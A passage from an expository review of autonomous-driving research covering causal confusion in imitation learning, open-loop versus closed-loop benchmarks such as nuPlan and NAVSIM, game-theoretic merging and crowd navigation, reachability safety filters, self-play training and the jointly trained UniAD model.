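A copy can also learn the wrong reason for the expert's actions. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a network that learns to brake from images that include a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking in the recordings very well from the light alone, without learning anything about pedestrians. On the road, the light comes on only after the car has started to brake, so a network that relies on the light never brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard drives better, despite having less information, because it has to learn to brake for the pedestrian.

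The car's own recent behaviour can mislead a network in the same way. Suppose a driver brakes for 2 seconds out of every 20, and the recording has ten steps a second. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong at only 2 steps in every 200, when the braking starts and when it stops, so it is 99 per cent accurate on the recording. But a cruising car that followed this policy would never brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as widespread.

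De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the policy's input. In Pong, the previous action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. The policy with this number made smaller errors on recordings it had not trained on, but it scored worse when it played.

They also cite an earlier experiment in which another team trained two driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One received the car's past positions and the other did not. The policy with the history predicted the recorded driving better (0.834 compared with 0.989, where lower is better). But when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other policy did and averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38. The number of collisions varied widely for both policies.

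The simplest fix is to hide the misleading input, but an input such as the car's past positions also carries useful information, including how fast the car is approaching a bend. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any selection of its inputs. They then found the right selection by trying several in the task or by asking the expert what to do in situations where different selections led to different actions. DAgger also helps, because it collects cases in which a pedestrian is ahead, the brake light is off and the expert says to brake. *GABRIL* (2025) describes causal confusion as common and uses records of where a person was looking to direct the network to the relevant parts of the image.

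*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) points out that a policy with causal confusion has a low error on recordings but performs poorly in use. An open-loop test, which measures only the error on recordings, therefore can't reveal the confusion and may even favour the confused policy.

### What planning scores on recorded drives measured

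For several years, researchers compared end-to-end driving models on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, by measuring how far each planned path was from the human driver's. The small network described earlier, which received only the car's past movement, cut the average error by about 20 per cent, according to *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that models with cameras relied mostly on the car's speed if they also received it, and made little use of the camera images. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the fairly simple driving in the recordings. On a straight road, continuing at the same speed is usually close to what the driver did.

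nuPlan, the simulator that Bouzidi and colleagues used, made it possible to compare the two kinds of test directly. As *NuPlan* (2021) describes, it has an open-loop test and two closed-loop tests. In one closed-loop test, the other vehicles follow the recording. In the other, a simple program drives them and they react.

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) ran several planners through all three tests on 1,118 scenes. Each simulation lasted 15 seconds, and every planner received a detailed map and the true positions of everything around it. The open-loop score measures how closely the planned path matches the human driver's over eight seconds. The closed-loop scores cover collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. All the scores run from 0 to 100.

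| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules, with a learned addition) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human driver's path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

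The learned planners with the best open-loop scores drove worst. IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, is a car-following formula more than twenty years old. It follows the centre of the lane and sets the car's acceleration to:

a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle in front and s* the gap it should keep. The constants a and δ set how strongly and smoothly the car accelerates. On an empty road at the target speed, the acceleration is zero. When the gap shrinks to s*, the car stops accelerating or brakes. IDM's lane or speed often differed from the human driver's, which lowered its open-loop score, but it kept the car on the road.

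PDM-Open was a small network whose only inputs were the car's own motion and the centre line of its route, so it had no information about other vehicles. It still had the best open-loop score of any planner. In one example, its small errors built up until the car left the road.

Some of the results look like causal confusion. When Dauner and colleagues gave a version of PDM-Open without the centre line two seconds of the car's past motion, its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but its closed-loop score with reacting traffic fell from 51 to 38. The past motion made little difference when the model also had the centre line. PlanCNN, which drove best among the learned planners, did not receive the car's own speed, and Dauner and colleagues suggest this may be why it drove better.

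PDM-Hybrid's open-loop score was a poor measure of its driving. PDM-Closed runs IDM with 15 different settings, simulates the outcome of each and picks the best. PDM-Hybrid adds a network that adjusts the planned path, but only the part more than two seconds ahead. The simulated car's controller used only the first two seconds, so the two planners drove identically. Yet PDM-Hybrid's open-loop score was 84, double PDM-Closed's 42. When the team let the network adjust the whole path, the open-loop score rose slightly to 87, but the closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

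The closed-loop tests had faults as well. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a later paper on the benchmark, warns that IDM may have had an unfair advantage because a similar formula drove the reacting traffic. That can't fully explain IDM's lead, since it also beat the learned planners when traffic followed the recording, although it beat PlanCNN by only 3 points. PDM-Closed chose its plans with a score much like the benchmark's own, and it never changed lanes. The table's results are dated and don't show that rule-based planners drive better than current learned ones, but they do show that the same planners can rank in nearly opposite orders in the two kinds of test.

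### Why accurate forecasts did not mean good driving

Prediction has a similar gap between its scores and its usefulness. To find the cause, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested eight prediction methods in a simulated car in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* The methods ranged from assuming that everyone keeps a constant speed to large neural networks. The simulator filled real road layouts with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. In each experiment, the car drove 50 short trips with each method, and the team scored its driving on safety, speed and comfort.

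They used two planners. The simpler one picked a speed that avoided the forecast paths, while the other planned further ahead and allowed for uncertainty and other people's responses. The recorded data for training and testing the methods came from the same simulator, so differences between simulation and real roads could not explain the results.

If driving got worse in a perfectly regular way as forecasting errors grew, the correlation between forecasting error and driving performance would be −1. With errors measured on the recorded data, the study's figures imply a correlation of about 0 for the simpler planner and about +0.65 for the other. The positive correlation would suggest that larger errors led to better driving, which Tran and colleagues reject as unrealistic. When they measured the errors during the drives themselves, the correlations were about −0.77 and −0.51.

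In live driving, a robot's forecast affects what happens next. If the predictor in a merging car forecasts that the driver behind will close the gap, the car may wait, which gives the driver no reason to slow down and can make the forecast come true. In a recording, the driver responds the same way whichever predictor is tested. People who change their behaviour in response to the robot cause further problems for planning.

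Tran and colleagues call this effect the dynamics gap and say it accounts for 77.0 per cent of the discrepancy with the simpler planner and 70.3 per cent with the other. By the same measure, allowing several possible paths per person also accounts for 70 per cent with the simpler planner, so the factors must overlap and their percentages can't be added together. The exact percentages don't mean much because they are based on only eight methods.

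Computing time also affected the driving score, an effect that tests on recorded data don't measure. When the simulation ran in real time with the more advanced planner, the constant-speed forecast took a thousandth of a second and led to a driving score of 0.753. A neural network called HiVT took 24 times as long and scored 0.616. When the team slowed the simulation to a thirtieth of normal speed, which gave the planner more time, the scores were nearly equal at 0.761 and 0.753.

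Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between driving performance and whether forecasts stayed consistent from moment to moment, but Bouzidi and colleagues found that consistency mattered in the nuPlan experiment described earlier. The two teams used different planners and simulators, so both results may be right.

### One learned part or several

Compounding error and causal confusion can occur in a system with only one part. The kart that kept falling off its track had one very simple controller, and the dashboard example involves a single network. A company that replaces its modular system with a single end-to-end model still has to deal with both problems.

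The gap that Tran and colleagues measured requires at least two parts, because a forecast affects the traffic only when a planner acts on it. With a different planner, the same predictor has to forecast different traffic, so nobody can state its accuracy in use without naming the planner. The failure of the map network and its planner also required both parts, because each one's errors worsened the other's inputs.

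This affects how engineers should measure the combination effect. Suppose perception causes 2 failures in 10,000 merges when they test it on recordings of human drivers, but 6 when its output guides a car whose other parts are perfect (the numbers are invented). The 4 extra failures come from perception's effect on where the car goes. An engineer who compares the complete robot with the parts' open-loop records would wrongly attribute them to the combination. A closed-loop perfect-information substitution avoids this mistake because the version with only real perception already includes those failures.

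### Do newer tests do better?

Closed-loop tests are slow, and their results vary from run to run, so researchers have tried to make better use of recordings. In the benchmark NAVSIM, a planner receives recorded sensor data and plans once. The simulator moves the car along that plan for four seconds while the other traffic follows the recording. The score rewards safe progress instead of similarity to the human driver's path:

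score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. TTC measures whether the car keeps enough time before a possible collision, C measures comfort and EP measures progress. Each runs from 0 to 1. A plan that takes the car off the road scores 0 overall, regardless of its other scores. A plan with 0.8 for progress and 1 for everything else scores 0.92.

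The car gets no new observation during those four seconds, so the test can't show compounding error. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, therefore classes the first version of NAVSIM as an open-loop test with simulation-based scores. The second version adds a stage in which the planner has to plan again, using artificial sensor data from a position that depends on its first plan, so the test covers at least one step of the feedback. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared two such four-second stages with eight-second closed-loop runs in nuPlan and reported a strong correlation, especially for learned planners.

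*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. For the eight methods with complete results on both, the rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means the same order in both tests. The older measure, distance from the human driver's path, did much worse. For seven methods, the paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between this distance and the driving score, but the numbers in its table give −0.14, and both values are too weak to distinguish from chance.

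The newer score appears to track closed-loop driving better, but the comparison covers only eight methods. The usual approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 0.98. The results also come from different papers, and a method's training data may differ between the two benchmarks.

The two tests also ranked individual methods differently. SafeDrive had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and ranked third overall on NAVSIM, but it ranked fifth on Bench2Drive. Of the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress correlated most strongly with the closed-loop result, at 0.83. Collision avoidance correlated at only 0.45, partly because the eight methods' scores on it varied so little, from 97.8 to 99.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to penalties for driving too slowly. That is doubtful, because they also say that the version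 of Bench2Drive behind these scores reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit.

Open-loop scores may be more useful for comparing versions of the same design. Wang and colleagues cite research by Waymo in which the training error and the closed-loop failure rate followed a regular curve as engineers gave one type of model more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold across different types of model. A company could therefore use recordings to check whether its latest model is better than the previous one, but not whether a competitor's design drives more safely.

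These studies compare one simulated or recorded test with another, so they don't show how well any score predicts crashes on a road. More realistic simulators are becoming available, such as AlpaSim, which generates lifelike camera images as the car moves, according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. But lifelike images don't make the other drivers behave realistically. In nuPlan, Dauner and colleagues found the replayed traffic too aggressive, because it ignored the car, and the reacting traffic too passive. The human driver's recorded path scored 94 with the replayed traffic but only 80 with the reacting traffic.

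## Planning among people who react to the robot

As the on-ramp merge showed, a single forecast made before planning can't allow for how the driver behind will respond to the plan. Alternating between prediction and planning until neither changes doesn't solve this, because the result depends on the first forecast. The robot will wait if that forecast was that the driver would hold speed, and merge if it was that the driver would slow down.

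### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described what they named the freezing robot problem. When a robot moves through a crowd and the surroundings become complex enough, its planner rates every path ahead as unsafe, and the robot stops.

A robot's forecast of a walker's position becomes less certain further into the future, and within a few seconds the predicted possible positions of a whole crowd can cover the floor. Many researchers therefore tried to make forecasts more precise. In his doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) argues that more precise forecasts help only up to a certain density of people.

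His argument starts with a robot that knows everyone's future path exactly. Its planner scores each possible path by its length plus penalties for collisions, and looks for the lowest score. Each extra person takes up more of the same floor, so the lowest possible score rises as the crowd grows, until no free path is left. Uncertainty about where people will go makes this worse, because each person might be in more places.

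The "exact" forecasts in this argument are fixed paths that don't depend on what the robot does. If four people are walking towards the robot, shoulder to shoulder, in a corridor three metres wide, a forecast that they will continue that way leaves no gap. But two of them would probably move apart when they saw the robot coming. Trautman's examples show real pedestrians making room for one another in this way. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats the point that a robot which doesn't expect cooperation will choose an evasive detour even when its forecasts for individuals are perfect.

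One remedy is to forecast the crowd's response to each path the robot might take. Trautman rejects the simplest version, which assumes that everyone will give way, because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. He treats the robot as one more walker instead. His method starts with a separate forecast for each walker, including the robot, and considers combinations of their paths. It then multiplies the probability of each combination by a factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

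1 − α exp(−d²/2h²)

Here d is the distance between two walkers, h sets the safety margin and α sets how strongly the method penalises closeness. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the walkers are in the same spot, 0.40 if they are h apart and 0.99 if they are 3h apart. The method therefore rates combinations in which everyone shifts a little as likely. The robot finds the most probable combination and follows its own path in it. If someone doesn't make room, new observations gradually outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around that person.

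In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to cross six metres of floor, and the team collected 488 runs over about three months. At densities near one person per square metre, the best version of the cooperative planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A third planner, which mostly reacted to whatever was nearby, failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

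This is good evidence that modelling cooperation helps, although the conditions were not quite natural. An operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which the team thinks probably influenced the crowd. Ceiling cameras tracked people, so the trial gives little evidence of how the planner would cope with errors from the robot's own sensors. Cooperation also depended on people noticing the robot. Diners hardly saw the first design in a crowd, so the team gave it a body about the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

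*Frozone* (2020) guides a robot through moderately dense crowds, of up to one person per square metre, without assuming that people will cooperate. It picks out the pedestrians who might cause the robot to freeze, works out the area where that could happen and steers the robot away from it.

### Leaders, followers and equilibria

Trautman's factor raises the predicted probability that people will keep apart, but it does not represent what they want. A driver who is late for work and one who is looking for a parking space may respond very differently to the same merge. Game-theoretic planning models what each person wants as a reward, a number that is higher for outcomes that person prefers.

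Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed an influential version for cars in 2016. The robot is the leader and the human driver is the follower. Let u_R be the robot's plan, u_H the driver's plan, and R_R and R_H their rewards. The planner first works out the driver's best response to each plan the robot might choose:

u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H)

It then chooses the u_R that maximises R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R)). The forecast is now part of the planning problem, so it changes with the plan. Sadigh and colleagues estimated the driver's reward from examples of human driving. In a driving simulator, their car influenced people in ways that nobody had programmed. At a crossroads, for example, it backed up slightly, which encouraged the human driver to go first.

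This formulation assumes that the driver knows the robot's plan and adapts to it. In a general dynamic game, nobody has to go first. Each agent i has a cost Jᵢ, which depends on everyone's plans because they all affect how the scene develops. A set of plans u₁*, …, u_N* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every other plan uᵢ that agent could choose,

Jᵢ(uᵢ*, u₋ᵢ*) ≤ Jᵢ(uᵢ, u₋ᵢ*)

where u₋ᵢ* stands for the plans of all the other agents. In other words, nobody can do better by changing only their own plan. A plan can be a fixed series of actions or a rule for responding to events, such as "brake if the car on the ramp crosses the line". Rules are closer to how people drive, but they make the equilibrium harder to compute.

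### A merge with two equilibria

Suppose the robot on the ramp can merge or wait, and the driver behind can yield or hold speed. The table gives invented penalties, roughly in seconds of delay, with a collision counted as 100. Each cell lists the robot's penalty first.

| | Driver yields | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot merges | 0, 2 | 100, 100 |
| Robot waits | 5, 3 | 4, 0 |

If the robot merges and the driver yields, neither would gain by switching alone. The robot would lose 5 by waiting, and the driver would cause a collision by holding speed. The same is true if the robot waits and the driver holds speed. Both outcomes are equilibria. (There is a third, in which both choose at random and occasionally crash.)

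The robot prefers the first equilibrium and the driver prefers the second. If the robot acts as leader, it merges and expects the driver to yield. If the driver acts as leader, the driver keeps a steady speed and expects the robot to wait. If both act as leaders, they collide, even though both have the correct numbers for the whole table.

A collision can also happen because the robot has a wrong estimate of what the driver wants. Suppose the driver and the robot must choose in the same half-second. The driver has found robots to be cautious and puts the chance that this one will merge at 10 per cent. According to the table, the driver's expected cost is then 10 for holding speed and about 2.9 for yielding. The robot's planner has a good model of how drivers see robots, so it makes the same calculation, predicts that the driver will yield, and merges.

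But a van that the robot's sensors can't see is following close behind the driver. Braking could get the driver hit from behind, so the actual penalty for yielding is 20, and holding speed, at 10, is the better choice. The driver holds speed, the robot merges, and they collide.

Both choices were reasonable given the information each side had. The planner calculated correctly, and the perception system could not have detected the van, but the robot made no allowance for the possibility that one was there. If r is the probability that yielding has this high a cost for the driver, the robot's expected cost is 100r for merging and 5 − r for waiting. Merging is better only if r is below about 5 per cent. A planner that uses only the most likely value of the driver's cost would merge even if r were 40 per cent.

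### Working out what other people want

The robot can narrow down a driver's preferences by watching them drive. In 2020, Simon Le Cleac'h, Mac Schwager and Zachary Manchester built LUCIDGames, a planner that does this. It represents each driver's preferences with a few unknown numbers, such as a preferred speed or how much room the driver likes to keep. The planner solves the game for several sets of values, compares the solutions with what the drivers did, and moves its estimate towards the values that fitted best. The robot leaves more room around a car when the estimate is less certain. In simulated driving, the planner updated 40 times a second.

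At each update, the type of filter in LUCIDGames typically tests 2n + 1 sets of values for n unknown numbers, and it solves a game for each set. Three unknown numbers for each of three drivers would mean 19 games per update, or 760 a second at 40 updates a second.

Other kinds of uncertainty multiply the work. Suppose perception leaves five possibilities for a driver's position and speed, the driver may have any of four intentions, and there are three plausible versions of what the driver expects the robot to do. That makes 60 cases for one driver and 216,000 for three (again with invented numbers). The driver's expectations must be included because, in the merge example, the 10 per cent affected the driver's choice as much as the costs did. Strictly, those expectations depend on what the driver thinks the robot expects, and so on without end. Assuming an equilibrium ends this regress, because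 it means assuming that everyone's expectations are right.

Researchers reduce the number of cases by modelling the robot's encounter with each person separately, or by assuming that the robot measures every position exactly. In the merge, a model of only the robot and the driver would leave out the van.

### Safety filters as a worst-case game

A safety filter can mostly avoid modeling what a driver wants by assuming that the driver is trying to cause a crash. If the robot can avoid a crash with this driver, it can avoid one with any driver who has the same physical abilities. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a mathematical method for finding the situations from which the robot can avoid a crash whatever the driver does.

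The calculation starts with a margin ℓ(x) for every state x of the two cars, which is positive when they are apart and zero or negative when they touch. The value V of a state is the smallest margin that will occur if the robot does its best and the driver does their worst. In a simplified version with separate time steps, the rule is:

V(x) = min { ℓ(x), max over the robot's actions of [ min over the driver's actions of V(next state) ] }

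A state is dangerous if the cars are touching in it, or if the driver can force a dangerous state from it whatever the robot does. The computer applies this rule backwards from the end of the period. The states where V is zero or less form the unsafe set. The planner drives freely until the robot reaches the edge of this set, then the filter takes over and chooses the action that keeps V as high as possible.

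In a simple case, a robot follows another car and both are travelling at 25 metres per second. The robot can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 62.5 metres to stop. The car in front might brake at 8 metres per second squared, in which case it could stop in 39.1 metres. Ignoring the robot's reaction time, V is therefore the gap minus 23.4 metres, and any gap of 23.4 metres or less is unsafe.

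The result depends heavily on what the other driver might do. If the car in front never braked harder than 6 metres per second squared, the unsafe gap would shrink to 10.4 metres. In the merge, the worst-case driver may accelerate to close the gap just as the robot moves over, so in dense traffic the filter keeps stopping the robot from merging.

Computing time is the other limitation. The standard method stores V on a grid, and if each variable takes 100 values, five variables need 10¹⁰ grid points and six need 10¹². According to Hu and colleagues, problems with more than five variables have traditionally been too large to solve. Describing two cars already takes five variables: two for their relative position, one for the difference in heading and one for each car's speed.

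### Trusting a driver as far as the evidence goes

A safety filter can restrict the robot less if it rules out actions that the driver is very unlikely to take. But if the driver then takes one of those actions, the filter doesn't protect the robot. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) let the robot adjust how much it rules out as it watches the driver.

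In their model, the driver plays a leader-follower game with the robot, in either role, and usually chooses actions with a high reward. The probability of a plan is proportional to e^(βR), where R is its reward and β measures how closely the driver follows the model. Suppose the driver has two options and one is better by 1 unit of reward. With β at 20, the driver almost certainly picks the better option. With β at 1, they pick it 73 per cent of the time, and with β at 0.1, only 52 per cent.

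The robot keeps a probability for each combination of role and β. When a driver does something the model rates as bad, the robot raises the probability of low β values. The filter discards plans with a probability below 0.001 and guards against the full range of steering and acceleration in the remaining plans. If β is probably low, the filter discards almost nothing, so the robot must again guard against the worst case.

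The team simulated cars merging at a roundabout and changing lanes on a highway, with 20 encounters for each type of driver. The override rate is the share of time the filter was in control.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout: worst-case filter | Roundabout: adjusting filter | Highway: worst-case filter | Highway: adjusting filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
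| Follows it roughly | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted, ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

Neither filter allowed a collision. The adjusting filter intervened much less often than the worst-case filter with drivers who followed the game model, and almost as often with drivers who didn't. When the team removed the adjustment, so that the filter always relied on the game model, the robot collided with distracted drivers in 25 per cent of encounters. When they kept the adjustment but replaced the game with a model of drivers who ignore the robot, the filter was nearly as conservative as the worst-case one.

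These tests are small, so zero collisions in 20 encounters is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14 per cent. The "follows the model" driver also behaved exactly as the robot's model assumed, and the robot received accurate positions.

Tian and colleagues also applied the filters to 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The adjusting filter marked fewer of them as unsafe than the worst-case filter did. But drivers often broke even the least restrictive limits the method could produce, which the team calculated from what the other driver actually did next. People evidently trust one another more than this kind of filter allows.

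### Counting on what the robot will learn

The adjusting filter uses what the robot has learned so far but doesn't plan for what it will learn next. Deception Game, the planner by Hu and colleagues described earlier, does plan for this by including the robot's changing probabilities in the game. The opponent can therefore gain by deceiving the robot, which makes this dual control with an opponent who tries to hide information. In one simulation, a person crossing the road alternated between the movements of a pedestrian and those of a Segway rider to hide which they were. The car steered left, and the person's response showed that they were a pedestrian. Since a pedestrian can't move as fast as a Segway, the car could then pass safely in front.

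The earlier results came from a version with five variables, small enough to solve almost exactly on a grid. The full version added nine possible destinations for the person and had 18 variables, 11 of them for the robot's beliefs. A grid with 100 values for each variable would need 10³⁶ points, so Hu and colleagues instead trained two neural networks against each other, one driving the car and the other controlling the person. They ran 1,000 trials for each type of person and each planner. The table shows the percentage of trials that failed, meaning the car hit the person or left the road.

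| Simulated person | Trusts its best guess | Drops unlikely possibilities | Guards against everything | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive opponent who keeps to the planner's assumption | 40.7 | 31.2 | 22.3 | 5.7 |
| Deceptive opponent who breaks it | 62.5 | 51.3 | 8.1 | 36.4 |
| Opponent who ignores the robot's beliefs | 5.2 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 1.0 |
| Walker heading for a goal, with some randomness | 10.3 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.5 |

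The assumption is again that the robot already gives at least a minimum probability to the right type of person. Breaking it did far more harm here than in the small version.

Even when the assumption held, Deception Game was no longer free of failures, and neither was the planner that guarded against everything. Adding the person's possible destinations makes the model more realistic, but the theorem no longer covers the method, because it applies to the exact solution and a trained network only approximates that. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't give a guarantee in this case.

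Most people crossing a road aren't trying to cause a collision, so the last row may matter most in practice. There, Deception Game failed in 0.5 per cent of trials, about a tenth as often as the planner that guarded against everything. Counting both failures and trials that ran past the ten-second limit, that planner didn't complete 54.5 per cent of its trials with this walker, compared with 0.7 per cent for Deception Game.

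In a third test, a large neural network trained on recorded traffic supplied the forecasts, which raised the number of variables to 200. The car crossed safely in front of an opponent who turned suddenly, while a planner that simply replanned from each new forecast crashed. This shows the method can run with a modern predictor, but the main test covered only one intersection.

*Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) applies similar reasoning to road users the robot can't see yet. Suppose a robot car is behind a truck that blocks its view of the oncoming lane. A cautious planner assumes that a hidden car may be approaching and avoids everywhere that car could reach. Within a few seconds the hidden car could be anywhere in the lane, so the robot never overtakes. But if a car did appear, the robot would see it and could drop back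 behind the truck.

They describe this as a game in two stages. In the first, a hidden opponent can see the robot but the robot can't see the opponent. Once the opponent comes into view, the second stage begins, and both can react to each other. For each position on its planned path, the robot needs two sets of places:

- The danger zone contains every place from which the opponent could force a collision even after the robot had seen it.
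- The hidden set contains every place the opponent could have reached by then without being seen.

Zhang and Fisac prove that the robot can stay safe exactly when it has a path that avoids other obstacles and along which these two sets never overlap. On a hill that may hide a stopped car, this means the robot must always be able to stop within the distance it can see. With their braking limit of 8 metres per second squared, a car that can see 40 metres ahead can drive at up to about 25 metres per second.

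In tests in the CARLA simulator, a car using the planner first dropped back behind a truck to see more of the oncoming lane, then moved out while keeping the option of returning. It went back behind the truck when an oncoming car appeared early and finished overtaking when one appeared late. At a T-junction where parked trucks blocked part of the view, it drove through or stopped depending on when the other car came into sight. A planner that avoided everywhere a hidden car could reach stayed behind the truck and froze at the junction. On the hill, the new planner drove faster.

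These are demonstrations of single runs, without failure rates. The planner received the true position of every visible object. The proof depends on this, because a detector that missed a car in plain view would leave the robot with the wrong hidden set. The method also treats only one hidden road user at a time as an opponent it can react to, and handles any others in the older, more cautious way.

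Still, the experiment shows a benefit of combining perception and planning. A planner that treats the robot's view as fixed has to freeze at the junction, while one that accounts for how moving forward will improve the view can continue safely.

### Learning to drive through self-play

A robot can also learn to interact through self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the cars in a simulator and improve through trial and error. This is still a game, but the robot doesn't have to solve it while driving because the computing happens in training. Nobody has to write down how a driver would respond to each move.

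The largest public example is Gigaflow, which Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple described in 2025 in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in simulation without any examples of human driving. It then beat the best earlier results on three driving benchmarks, including nuPlan. In their own simulator it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

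That is strong evidence that a learned policy can handle dense interaction without solving an explicit game at each step, but weaker evidence about driving among people. The policy received a description of the scene instead of camera images, so the tests left out most perception errors. The long intervals between incidents were measured in traffic made up of copies of the policy. The other vehicles in the benchmarks follow recordings or fairly simple programs, and the nuPlan results showed that these can be too aggressive or too passive.

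Self-play also doesn't remove the problem of the two equilibria. A population of copies might settle on the rule that the merging car always goes first. They would never crash into one another, but they could crash into people who follow the opposite rule. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduced this risk by varying the simulated drivers' preferences, so that the policy was trained against many styles of driving. Only tests with people can show whether those styles cover the ways people respond to a driverless car.

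These results also don't show that explicit game models are unnecessary. Gigaflow's policy had an enormous amount of training, so its success doesn't show how a game-theoretic planner with comparable computing power would have done. The two approaches also overlap, since Deception Game relies on networks trained against each other. One advantage of an explicit game is that an engineer can read its assumptions, such as the minimum probability in Deception Game, and test what happens when they fail.

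### People who don't play equilibria

One objection is that people don't calculate equilibria, and often don't act as if they had. In a 1995 experiment, the economist Rosemarie Nagel asked people to choose a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for the person closest to two-thirds of the average. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, but the average first choice was about 37, as we would expect from people who think only a step or two ahead.

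Game models can plausibly describe traffic between people even if drivers don't calculate anything. Drivers have merged thousands of times, and habit and the rules of the road may bring them to an equilibrium they could never have worked out. This argument is less convincing when applied to someone who has never encountered a driverless car and doesn't know whether it will wait.

Tian and colleagues do better by treating the game as a hypothesis about each driver. Their distracted drivers weren't playing any game with the robot. The filter detected that the model fit them poorly and went back to guarding against anything they might do, and there were no collisions. However, this only works if a driver departs from the model early enough. A driver may behave exactly as predicted until they fail to yield, and by then the robot may already be in the lane.

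People also learn from robots, so a good model of human behaviour can become out of date. In the merging game, a driver does better to yield only if the robot has more than about a 3 per cent chance of merging. If a fleet's robots nearly always wait, drivers learn to hold their speed, and the robots then have to wait even more often. Drivers would learn to yield to more assertive robots, but regulators have already complained about robotaxis that push too hard. When a company changes how its cars merge, it also changes how the drivers around them behave, and data from before the change may no longer describe those drivers.

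## Training the whole system as one model

Elluswamy and Kendall think engineers cause many of these problems themselves by dividing driving into parts. If they are right, a single network that learns the whole task should avoid those problems. Joint training does reduce the loss of information between perception, prediction and planning. But in closed-loop tests, several jointly trained models detected an obstacle and still drove into it.

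### How a driving error reaches perception

In a modular system, engineers usually train perception to match labelled objects and prediction to match recorded movements. In joint training they also score the final plan, typically by its distance from the path a human driver took. A computer then works backwards from the planner through prediction to perception, calculates how much each adjustable number in the network contributed to the error, and changes each number slightly to reduce that error.

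The calculation multiplies the effect of each stage on the next. To use invented numbers for the on-ramp merge, if perception overestimates the speed of the car behind by 1 metre per second, the car's forecast position moves by 4 metres. Each metre of forecast moves the robot's planned position by 0.5 metres, and each metre in the plan adds 0.2 to the driving error. The speed mistake therefore adds 4 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.4, to the driving error, and training corrects perception to reduce it. If the plan doesn't depend on that car at all, the 0.5 becomes 0, and the driving error leads to no correction of perception. Joint training therefore concentrates on mistakes that change the plan, while ordinary detection scores don't give those mistakes extra weight.

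Joint training also affects what the parts pass to one another. If perception outputs a single label, the backward calculation stops there, because a tiny change in the network usually doesn't change the label. Designers therefore let perception pass on lists of learned numbers, which can represent a near-tie between "pedestrian" and "cyclist". Prediction also trains on perception's real output, including its errors, so it avoids the distribution shift that comes from training on hand-corrected tracks.

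Joint training corrects each part only through the error that engineers chose to measure. If a planner can copy a human driver fairly well from the car's own speed, as Li and colleagues found on nuScenes, that error stays low and training does little to correct perception.

### UniAD

The best-known example is UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues trained on nuScenes in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023). The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as a conceptual turning point because it organised every task around the final plan.

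UniAD turns the images from six cameras into an overhead grid of learned features. A tracking module keeps a list of learned numbers for the car and for each other road user, and a mapping module does the same for lanes and crossings. A motion module uses these lists to forecast several possible paths for the car and each other road user. An occupancy module forecasts which parts of the grid other road users will fill. The planner then combines the car's list with a command such as "turn left" and outputs a path.

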